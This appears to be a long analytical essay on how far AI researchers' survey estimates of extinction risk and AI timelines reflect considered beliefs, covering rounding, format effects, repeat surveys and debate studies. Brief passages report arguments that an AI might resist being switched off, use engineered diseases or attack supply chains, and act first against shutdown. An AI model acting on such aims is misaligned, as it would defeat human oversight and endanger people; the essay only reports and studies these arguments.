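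Consistent answers wouldn't be enough to show that respondents hold considered beliefs. Someone could make up 5% on the spot, remember it and answer every later question consistently. Asking whether an event is plausible gives some idea of what a 5% answer means. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% of 327 respondents agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Such a catastrophe needn't kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless, so it should be more likely than the outcomes in the ESPAI's 100-year question, to which at least half of respondents gave 5% or more. The linguists may have been less worried than other AI researchers. It is also possible that many people who give an event a 5% chance would not call it plausible.

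## Round numbers, fifty-fifty answers and very small probabilities

Hardly any AI researcher puts the chance of human extinction at 6%, 7% or 8%. People asked for a percentage tend to choose 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50. A round number can be a considered estimate that avoids false precision. But it can also mean "I have no idea" or "almost certainly not", and then the percentage doesn't reflect what the respondent believes.

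### How strongly the answers bunch

The published results from the 2023 ESPAI show answers bunching at round numbers, even without the individual responses. On the general extinction question, the median was 5%, so at least half of respondents answered 5% or less. Another 47% answered 10% or more, which leaves at most about 3% in between. On the long-run value question, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. So 20% of respondents, or about 540 people, answered at least 5% but less than 10%, and nearly all of them probably wrote exactly 5%.

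The spread of the answers supports the same conclusion. The middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points on the general extinction question and 29 on the loss-of-control question. Quartiles of 1% and 20% would produce the first figure, and 1% and 30% the second.

Even someone who has studied AI risk for years has no reason to write 4.7% instead of 5%, so rounding isn't a sign of carelessness. But it can make a result look more exact than it is. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which presents a tournament discussed below, pointed out that rounded answers pile up in peaks, and that a peak at the median shrinks its calculated margin of error. The same is true of the ESPAI. On the long-run value question, 42% of respondents answered below 5%, with a sampling error of about one point. So a second sample from the same population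 would almost certainly have a median of 5% again, but only because so many people choose that number.

The median can also be far from the most common answer. When Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%.

### Why the median can stay at 5% while opinion moves

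Suppose that 100 people answer an extinction question in two different years. These numbers are invented:

| Answer | People in year 1 | People in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 1% | 25 | 15 |
| 5% | 30 | 32 |
| 10% | 20 | 28 |
| 50% | 15 | 20 |

The share who answer 10% or more rises from 35% to 48%, and the mean rises from about 11% to about 15%. The median is 5% in both years because the people in the middle of the ranking still answer 5%. If three more people switched from 5% to 10%, the median would double to 10%.

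Rounding can hide a change in belief. If everyone's private estimate rose from 4% to 6% and everyone rounded to the nearest 5%, every answer would still be 5%.

On the long-run value question, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome would fall below 5% only if more than 8 in 100 respondents lowered their answers from 5% or more to less than 5%. It would reach 10% only if about 12 in 100 raised theirs to 10% or more. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9% while the median stayed at 5%. An unchanged median is therefore weak evidence that researchers' opinions haven't changed. The share of answers above some threshold is more informative.

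### Fifty-fifty as a way of saying "I don't know"

When surveys ask for the chance of something fairly unlikely, such as dying of breast cancer, too many people answer 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies to find out why. They suspected that some people write 50 because they have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind and use it to mean "I have no idea".

To distinguish a "fifty-fifty" that means "I don't know" from a real estimate of 50%, researchers changed the way people answered. Someone who believes the chance is 50% should give that answer in any format, but the excess of 50s appeared when people filled in a blank and vanished when they chose from a scale with explicit options. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*) found that the same excess was smaller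 when probabilities appeared as numbers than when they appeared only as words. This also suggests that the phrase "fifty-fifty" causes the problem, rather than the number.

A more direct method is to ask people what they meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and to say whether their answer was a good estimate or they didn't know. The researchers expected those who didn't know to favor 50, especially those with little education or poor number skills. AI researchers are good with numbers, so fewer of them may use 50 this way, but ESPAI respondents fill in a blank, the format that produces the excess of 50s.

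Fifty-fifty answers from people who had no idea would affect the ESPAI's mean much more than its median. Suppose that 10% of people asked the general extinction question wrote 50 for this reason. Without them, the mean would fall from 16.2% to 12.4%. The median would probably stay at 5%, just as it would without the respondents who have a particular interest in the subject.

The median probability given for HLMI within 40 years was exactly 50%. Some respondents may have answered 50% because they had no idea, and an obvious sign would be giving 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years alike. However, such answers can't explain why the fixed-years framing produces later dates than the fixed-probabilities framing. The median answer for 10 years was 10%, so an answer of 50% makes HLMI look closer, and the gap between the framings would be larger without these answers.

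Deleting every answer of 50 would discard some sincere ones. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) considers how to redistribute the excess 50s among other numbers. That may repair the overall distribution, but it can't recover what any one person thinks, and people who answered 50 because they had no idea didn't have another number in mind.

### Treating a rounded answer as a range

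In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed a way to work with rounded answers. They used the percentages a person gave across many questions to infer how coarsely that person rounds, then replaced each answer with the range of values it could stand for.

A hypothetical ESPAI respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 60% within 40. The same person answers 20%, 50% and 80% for a narrower milestone, and 10% for extinction. Every answer is a multiple of 10, so this person seems to round to the nearest 10, and the 10% for extinction could mean anything from 5% to 15%. If one of the other answers had been 25%, the person would seem to round to the nearest 5, and the range would narrow to 7.5% to 12.5%. If all the answers had been 0%, 50% or 100%, an answer of 50% could mean anything from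 25% to 75%, or no view at all.

Anyone who answers 5% evidently doesn't round everything to the nearest 10, so the answer can stand for 2.5% to 7.5% at most. The ESPAI's headline median of 5% should have roughly the same range. That makes it imprecise, but even 2.5% is far from negligible.

This works only if people round their answers about as coarsely on one subject as on another. A researcher might have fairly exact views on timing but only a vague sense of the danger. The written number must also be close to the person's real estimate. If someone writes 5% for a chance they would otherwise call one in a million, no rounding rule will reveal the discrepancy.

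### Guesses about what colleagues think

The 2024 survey on AI and subjective experience provides a small test of whether AI researchers answer 50% when they don't know. Dreksler and colleagues asked some researchers for the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, then asked them to predict the median answers of AI researchers and of the public.

| Probability for 2034, according to AI researchers | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
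|---|---|---|---|
| Their own forecast | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| Their guess about AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Their guess about the public | 30% | 50% | 75% |

The researchers presumably knew less about other people's views than about their own. When they guessed those views, their median answer was exactly 50% for both groups, while the true medians were 25% and 30%. We would expect this if many of them wrote 50 because they had no better idea.

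But not all of them were doing this. On average, they guessed 44% for colleagues and 53% for the public, so some of them thought the public would be more inclined to expect machines with experiences. They may also have sincerely overestimated how much other people believe in the possibility.

Other researchers in the survey guessed the year in which their colleagues would put the chance at 50%. Their median guess was 2049.5, and the true median was 2050. The answer was a year, so nobody could write "fifty-fifty". But 2050 is a round number that people may choose when they are unsure, and two groups that both did so would appear to agree. The close match therefore does not establish that researchers know their colleagues' views and that the percentage format hid this.

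### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

The largest known effect of answer format on extinction estimates appeared in a survey of the public. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran it alongside the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast and debated threats to humanity. For the public survey, Karger's team recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The graduates came largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Bridget Williams and the institute.

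The respondents first gave their estimates as percentages. Later, the team showed the same people ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin flip landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then estimated each risk again by filling in X in "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | First median divided by second |
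|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median in one format is almost a million times the median in the other. If AI researchers' answers varied as much with the format, the 5% would be useless as a measure of how much risk they see.

The experiment changed the format and added the examples at once, so we can't tell which mattered. The format probably had some effect by itself. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%". A person who wants to express mild worry would therefore choose a lower probability when writing odds. The guide also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, which the list of examples required people to do. Someone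 who had answered 0% the first time couldn't write zero in the "1 in X" format and had to choose a very large X instead.

The medians also don't show that most people changed their minds that much. About half of the group had first put the chance of AI causing extinction at 2% or less. If those people all switched to 1 in 30 million or less and everyone else kept their first answer, the median would fall just as far. The experiment would then mostly have shown what people meant by 0%, 1% and 2%, not that people who say 10% mean one in a million. Comparing each person's two answers would settle this.

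### Did the examples correct an error or create one?

Discussing the experiment in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger says he suspects that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000, because few events in daily life are that rare. If he is right, the examples teach people a scale they lacked, and their second answer is better.

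Karger also raises the opposite possibility, that a list of tiny probabilities may act as an anchor, pulling people's estimates towards it whether or not it is relevant. When his team went back to the public with the lowest probabilities cut from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. An answer that depends on where the list ends can't be an estimate of the risk. Karger says those people may just have been trying to say that the risk is very low. If so, the 1 in 30 million, like the 2%, was not a considered belief.

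Examples can still help someone who reasons about them. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez reasoned that fatal allergies to stings are probably more common than fatal lightning strikes, and raised the estimate above that anchor, to one in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around one in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger says that nobody knows whether examples improve estimates on average.

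Researchers can test question formats on risks with known frequencies, such as lightning or falling refrigerators, to see which gives the most accurate answers. Karger described early results from such an experiment, with a few hundred people, in which some formats did better than others. The format that does best on these risks might not work as well for extinction, which has no past frequency to check answers against.

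### Grace's replies

Grace discusses the experiment in the AI Impacts FAQ and gives four reasons to doubt that people who answer "5%" mean a much smaller chance. One is that a person who thinks the chance is 0.0001% but feels they should enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but points out that this can't affect the median and hardly affects the mean.

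This is a good reply if respondents have a tiny number in mind and round it. It works less well if they only feel that extinction is unlikely and look for a number to express that, because 5% is a natural choice. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%. If some researchers use numbers this way, it would not take many of them to change the median. On the long-run value question, the median would drop below 5% if a little over two fifths of the people who wrote 5% really meant something lower. But for it to fall to one in a million, those people and everyone who answered below 5% would have to mean something that small.

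Grace also asks whether 10% would stand for less than 2% if 5% stands for less than 1%, and what 50% would then mean. Nearly half of the general group answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them were trying to describe a tiny risk. This rules out everyone inflating their estimate in the same way, but some people may mean what they write while others write 5% for "hardly any chance".

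As far as Grace knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, in members of the public. In September 2024 Karger said that his team hadn't yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. The effect would probably be weaker in AI researchers, who are used to small numbers. But it was so large in the public that even a much weaker version would matter. If the format lowered AI researchers' median by a factor of 100, 5% would become 1 in 2,000. Their training also doesn't protect them from the framing effects in the timing questions.

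Finally, Grace argues that if thinking carefully about small probabilities made people radically lower their estimates, those who had thought more about AI's impacts should already have lowered theirs. In fact, their median estimate was higher. This is some evidence, but people can read about AI for years without comparing its danger with a small risk such as being struck by lightning.

### Forecasters who use small odds

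The XPT comes closest to showing how experts estimate small probabilities when they take them seriously. Its participants, unlike the public sample, spent months on their forecasts and explained them in writing. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI.

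Among 88 superforecasters who estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, leaves out the most extreme answers and converts the rest into annual risks. For extinction overall and for three specific causes, the 95th percentile was still between 66,500 and 489,000 times the 5th. Superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 answers of exactly zero.

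ESPAI respondents who use only whole percentages can't express this much disagreement. Their answers above zero run from 1% to 100%, so the highest can be at most 100 times the lowest. The many respondents who gave low answers may include some who think extinction has a one in 200 chance and others who think it is practically impossible.

The answers of the tournament's 29 AI experts were less spread out than the superforecasters' on the same question. All but two experts gave answers between about one in a thousand and near certainty. Part of the difference is due to group size, since a group of 88 will usually include more extreme answers than a group of 29. But the same experts' answers about extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. They could use tiny probabilities when an event seemed remote to them, though almost none of them did for extinction by 2100.

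This supports Grace. The AI experts' answers for 2100 were fairly evenly spread across the tenfold ranges 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10% and 10% to 100%. If ESPAI respondents' real estimates were spread the same way, about 13% of them would fall between 3% and 7.5%, close enough to be rounded to 5%. On the long-run value question, about 20% wrote 5% or slightly more. So most of the bunching at 5% could come from people rounding sincere estimates.

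The comparison isn't ideal, because the tournament's experts were not typical AI researchers. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of its experts, across all fields, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously. They had probably compared small risks with one another before, while most ESPAI respondents probably hadn't, so a list of examples would be more likely to change the ESPAI respondents' answers.

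## Whether the answers stay the same when the survey is repeated

A researcher with a settled forecast should give much the same one when asked again, unless something has happened to change it. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents of the 2016 survey, and 84 replied. As far as the team knew, nobody had resurveyed the respondents of an AI forecasting survey before. The team could compare 49 people's new HLMI forecasts with the ones they had given a little over three years earlier. Everyone got the 2016 definition and the same framing as the first time, so a change of wording can't explain a change of answer.

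| Median answer | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities (27 people): years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| Fixed years (22 people): chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

The first group's median date for a 50% chance hardly changed, from 2063 in 2016 to 2059 in 2019. The second group's probabilities fell by half or more. If people had kept to the same dates, their probabilities should have risen slightly, because 40 years from 2019 is three years later than 40 years from 2016. A fall like that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues combined the two groups, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people that could be random variation.

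### How closely each person's two answers agreed

Individual answers can change a lot even when the median barely does. Zhang and colleagues don't report a correlation between people's first and second answers. However, for some narrow milestones, only one re-interviewed person gave a forecast in a given framing, so those rows of the supplement show that person's answers in both years.

| Milestone | 2016 | 2019 |
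|---|---|---|
| *Years until a 50% chance* | | |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 5 | 10 |
| Write a bestselling novel | 50 | 70 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 200 | 5 |
| *Chance within 10 years* | | |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 20% | 10% |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 0% | 25% |
| Translate as well as an amateur | 20% | 60% |
| Match the best students in the Putnam | 0% | 10% |
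| Provide telephone banking | 1% | 10% |
| Transcribe speech | 75% | 99% |
| Beat professional testers at Atari games | 90% | 99% |

One person's answer fell from 200 years in 2016 to 5 in 2019, a change that is hard to explain by anything AI had achieved in mathematics by then. The other answers changed less. The seven ten-year probabilities have a correlation of 0.92 between the two years, but much of that may reflect differences between the milestones, since most researchers think machines will transcribe speech before they excel at the Putnam. The median answers of the full 2016 sample also correlate with the same seven 2019 answers, at 0.74. As few as three people may have given all seven answers, and the 2019 question set a stricter standard than the 2016 one.

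The long-run value question allows a better estimate, because 68 people answered it both times. Zhang and colleagues turned each person's five probabilities into a score from −2 (certain to be extremely bad) to 2 (certain to be extremely good). The average score was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019. Their published standard errors also imply a correlation between people's scores in the two years. If *S* is the standard error of the 2016 average, *D* is the standard error of the average change, and scores were equally spread out in both years, then

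*r* = 1 − *D*²/(2*S*²)

With *S* = 0.086 and *D* = 0.092, the correlation is about 0.43. This value is inferred from rounded figures and assumes that the team calculated *D* from each person's own change. With 68 people, the true value could easily be from 0.2 to 0.6.

The correlation would be near 0 if everyone had answered at random and near 1 if everyone had repeated a settled view. Researchers who were hopeful in 2016 tended to be hopeful in 2019, but scores typically moved by about three quarters of a point on a four-point scale. We would expect this if people worked out a new answer each time from fairly stable knowledge or feelings. But as with Converse's voters, the same correlation could arise if a minority had fixed views and the rest answered at random.

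A correlation for timelines would be even less certain. Among the 27 people in the fixed-probabilities group, a correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.15 to 0.74. The people who replied may also not be typical. Of those who replied, 14% did their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't, and researchers from Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner. People willing to answer twice may care more about the subject and have steadier views.

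The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a newer source of repeated answers. Every month it surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* covers a wave from April and May 2026, which included timelines for a scenario of rapid AI progress. Comparing each member's answers over time could show how consistent they are, which a revision by the panel as a whole doesn't show. Consistent answers would be weaker evidence than in the 2019 study that respondents held their beliefs before the survey, because LEAP's members expect more questions about AI and may remember their earlier answers.

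### Why steady medians say little about individuals

The ESPAI has repeated many of its questions, but mostly to different people. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes that edition as a rerun of the 2016 survey, with almost identical questions and authors from the same two conferences. Several questions concern an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over research and speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. Grace and colleagues report these results:

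| Median answer or combined forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of dramatically faster technological progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
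| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year in which HLMI reaches a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The medians for an intelligence explosion and for an extremely bad outcome look like the settled opinion of a profession. But a group's median can stay the same even if none of its members has an opinion. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each answer by drawing a card from a deck in which 30% of the cards say 1%, 25% say 5%, 25% say 10% and 20% say 50%. The median is 5%. A year later they return the cards, shuffle and draw again. The median will almost certainly be 5% again, and the share of people with each number will typically change by only a point or two. Yet the share who draw the same number twice will be only about

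0.30² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.255

or roughly one person in four, and the correlation between their first and second answers will be about zero. Repeated surveys of different people can show that the deck hasn't changed, but not whether anyone kept their card. The 68 people in the 2019 study illustrate the difference, since their average score barely changed while individual scores moved a lot.

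### A habit of writing 5%

Re-interviewing the same people could show whether they answer at random, but it couldn't rule out a shared habit. If researchers write "5%" for any disaster they find unlikely but can't exclude, each of them will give the same answer every time, and the median will be 5% in every edition of the survey, even though no one has estimated the risk.

Some evidence suggests the habit isn't universal. The median for an extremely bad outcome was only 2% in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, although they defined HLMI differently. The ESPAI's answers have also changed more than its median has. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If about three more in every hundred had done so, the median would have been 10% instead of 5%. A year later the share was 38%, and the median was still 5%.

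The timing forecasts are harder to explain by habit. The combined forecast for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 38 years away in 2022, so the predicted date stayed about the same. If researchers always answered "about 45 years away", the date would have moved from 2061 to 2067. The 2022 respondents were different people, but on the whole they had allowed for the six years that had passed.

A survey could test whether researchers write 5% out of habit by asking the same researchers about several other unlikely disasters, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano. If most of them wrote 5% for those too, we could learn very little about AI from their 5% answer for it.

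### What the jump after ChatGPT shows

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving only one year in the previous six. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing and found that it was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0001). The larger sample doesn't seem to explain the change either, because the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

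ChatGPT came out between the two editions, so the jump could be a careful response to surprising evidence. But ChatGPT was also widely covered in the news, and people who answer with whatever comes to mind would have changed their answers in the same direction.

Researchers' answers didn't all follow the headlines, which is one reason to think they responded to evidence. Two open letters made AI risk a major news story in 2023, yet the mean answer to the general extinction question hardly changed, and the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell. Both should have risen if respondents had simply absorbed the news. Forecasts for specific tasks also moved unevenly. Among the nearer milestones that appeared in both editions, writing bestselling fiction and translating a newly discovered language moved earlier by the most, while playing StarCraft and assembling LEGO were at the other end of the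 ranking. Someone who had seen a breakthrough in language models should revise their forecasts in roughly this way. There are exceptions, since a robot winning a 5-kilometer race moved earlier by more than writing a good history essay, but forecasts for tasks that are already nearly feasible have little room to move.

The size of the changes, however, suggests that the answers were less considered. Forecasts for the 32 tasks in both editions moved only one year earlier on average, compared with 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL. Longer forecasts have more room to move, but HLMI also changed far more as a proportion: the wait fell by over a third, while most of the tasks were less than ten years away. General excitement about AI would explain why the broadest questions moved most, since researchers know more about the specific tasks. Researchers could also have been responding to evidence,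 because a single system that can write, translate and program is stronger evidence about "every task" than about any one of them. The change in FAOL is harder to explain this way, because that forecast had moved more than 25 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI forecast stayed the same.

If the jump to earlier dates had been a passing mood, the dates should have moved back toward 2060 once the novelty wore off. AI Impacts sums up its 2024 survey of 1,580 respondents as "sooner than we thought", which doesn't suggest such a return. But both the progress and the publicity had continued, so the 2024 results can't show which of them the respondents were reacting to.

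Comparing individuals' answers before and after particular events could help show whether their forecasts respond to evidence or publicity. A monthly panel such as LEAP could compare months when AI was in the headlines without any technical advance with months when an important result got little coverage. Forecasts based on evidence should change mainly after the important results, and mainly for the abilities those results concerned. AI Impacts could also check whether any researchers answered both the 2022 and 2023 editions, and ask those who changed their forecast what changed their mind. A researcher who names a result they hadn't expected, and had given it a low probability in 2022, would have a much better claim to a considered belief than one who only remembers that everyone was talking about AI.

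## What happens when experts argue, read and reconsider

Repeated surveys make it hard to tell what changed people's minds, because the world also changes between answers. Another approach is to give people arguments and time to think, then ask them again before much else has happened. An hour of serious discussion should often change a number that a researcher made up on the spot, but should make little difference if they had already weighed the arguments.

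Whether experts change their answers after hearing arguments wouldn't settle whether they had thought those answers through. A thoughtful person should change their mind when they hear a good new argument, and people also defend answers they never thought about. In 2012, Lars Hall and colleagues asked passers-by in Sweden how far they agreed with some moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them on the form. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many argued for it. A researcher who wrote "5%" on a survey without thinking might defend it just as readily.

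The direction of the changes helps to tell these cases apart. Suppose a researcher gives extinction a probability *p*. They think there is a chance *q* that reading the arguments will raise their estimate to *a*, and that otherwise it will fall to *b*. To be consistent, they need

*p* = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Someone whose estimate is 10% might think the arguments have a one-in-four chance of moving it to 28% and a three-in-four chance of moving it to 4%, an average of 10%. But if they expect the arguments to raise their estimate to 20% on average, they should already answer 20%. So if people have taken the well-known arguments into account, hearing them again should leave the group's average about the same. If nearly everyone moves in the same direction, either the arguments were new to them or something else changed their answers, such as a wish to please the speaker.

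### An hour's conversation

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, the ESPAI's two original conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes how Gates emailed strangers, paid those who took part and talked to each of them on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes. The email asked about the benefits and risks of AI but didn't mention AI safety. Few people replied, so the sample probably leans towards those who were friendly and curious.

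Gates took the researchers through an argument in steps, starting with whether AI could ever do all current human jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives. Gates then introduced the alignment problem by describing an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and pointed out that engineers struggle to turn such wishes into mathematics. The researchers responded to the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Another step covered instrumental incentives, the idea that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

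About 75% said at some point that very general AI would arrive. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point. They also disagreed about the instrumental argument. Those who rejected the alignment argument often said that engineers would solve the problem during normal development, that testing would catch failures before release, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

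Many of the researchers seem to have been forming their opinions as they talked. Nine gave a rough date for very general AI and said elsewhere in the same interview that it wouldn't happen. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. Some of them may have accepted that systems will fail to do what their designers intended but denied that this is dangerous. The counts are also rough, because the person who labeled most of the statements wasn't the interviewer, and nobody systematically checked the labels. Still, a researcher with a settled view of the argument would be unlikely to call it both valid and invalid within an hour.

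Most of the researchers (76%) had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who called the alignment argument valid, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. They may have known the idea under another name. If not, more than half of those who agreed with the argument had first heard it only a few minutes earlier.

Gates contacted the researchers again five to six months later. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. If the researchers had already thought the subject through, one conversation with a stranger shouldn't have had a lasting effect on half of them.

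But "a lasting effect" could mean anything from learning a new term to abandoning a research program, and the figure doesn't show whether people became more or less worried. Gates also didn't ask for probabilities before and after the interview. People may also exaggerate the effect of a conversation when a friendly interviewer asks about it. The interviews suggest that many researchers had unfinished views, but they are weaker evidence of where those views would end up.

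### Before and after a public talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares audience members' estimates from before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people in the audience, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

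The changes depended on how much people had previously heard or read about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates after the talk and none lowered theirs, so their first answers evidently hadn't allowed for the arguments they were about to hear. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, eight gave the same answer again and two lowered theirs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also found no significant relationship between familiarity and people's estimates before the talk. These results are what we would expect if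 familiarity with the arguments makes an estimate more stable.

The experts in the audience had rated their own familiarity with the debate and may not have worked in AI. Soares was both the main speaker and one of the study's two authors, and there was no comparison group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just listened for an hour to someone who plainly wanted them to. The survey offered only seven ranges, which makes answers look steadier, since a person could go from 41% to 59% without changing range.

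The newcomers' confidence also rose, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than in any other group. Someone who answers the ESPAI confidently may therefore have thought about the subject for years or only heard a single talk on it.

Field used random assignment to avoid some of these problems, but gave AI experts less than five minutes of reading and found no clear change in their concern. Even an hour is very little time to form a view on the future of humanity, so what people say after months is worth examining.

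### Months of debate in a tournament

The largest attempt to make experts reconsider is the XPT, a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialized in AI, and the others in nuclear war, climate, biological threats or long-run risks in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The two groups debated each other only in the later of the tournament's four stages. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions.

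Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute gave prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy on the long-range questions, so it used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more the closer they came. To do well, they had to understand the views of people they disagreed with.

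These were the final medians for AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

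After months of discussion, the AI experts' median probability estimate for extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few minds changed even among the most active participants, even though it had paid people to be persuasive.

Participants had reasons for their forecasts. Those who thought extinction unlikely argued that many people live in remote places, that killing them would be difficult and pointless, and that humans would fight back. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or attack supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. They said it might also act first to prevent people from shutting it down. Even if some of these arguments are wrong, participants spent months making and answering them, so they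 weren't picking numbers just to complete a survey.

But the tournament is weaker evidence about what debate can do than its length suggests. In comments on the institute's announcement, several participants recalled that by the time the two sides met, they had lost energy and no longer had to post in the discussions. One doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects and wished for calls instead. Another suspected that organizing people into teams had made them stubborn. About half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

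Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for why participants didn't converge. They may have looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, especially when a forecast was so long-range that nobody would live to see whether it was right. The lack of convergence would be more puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence like ideal statisticians. Consistent with this explanation, strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

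A survey after the tournament shows that some of the disagreement was about timing. Participants gave their estimates again, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the economy as much as such a substitute would.

| Chance that AI causes extinction | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
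|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
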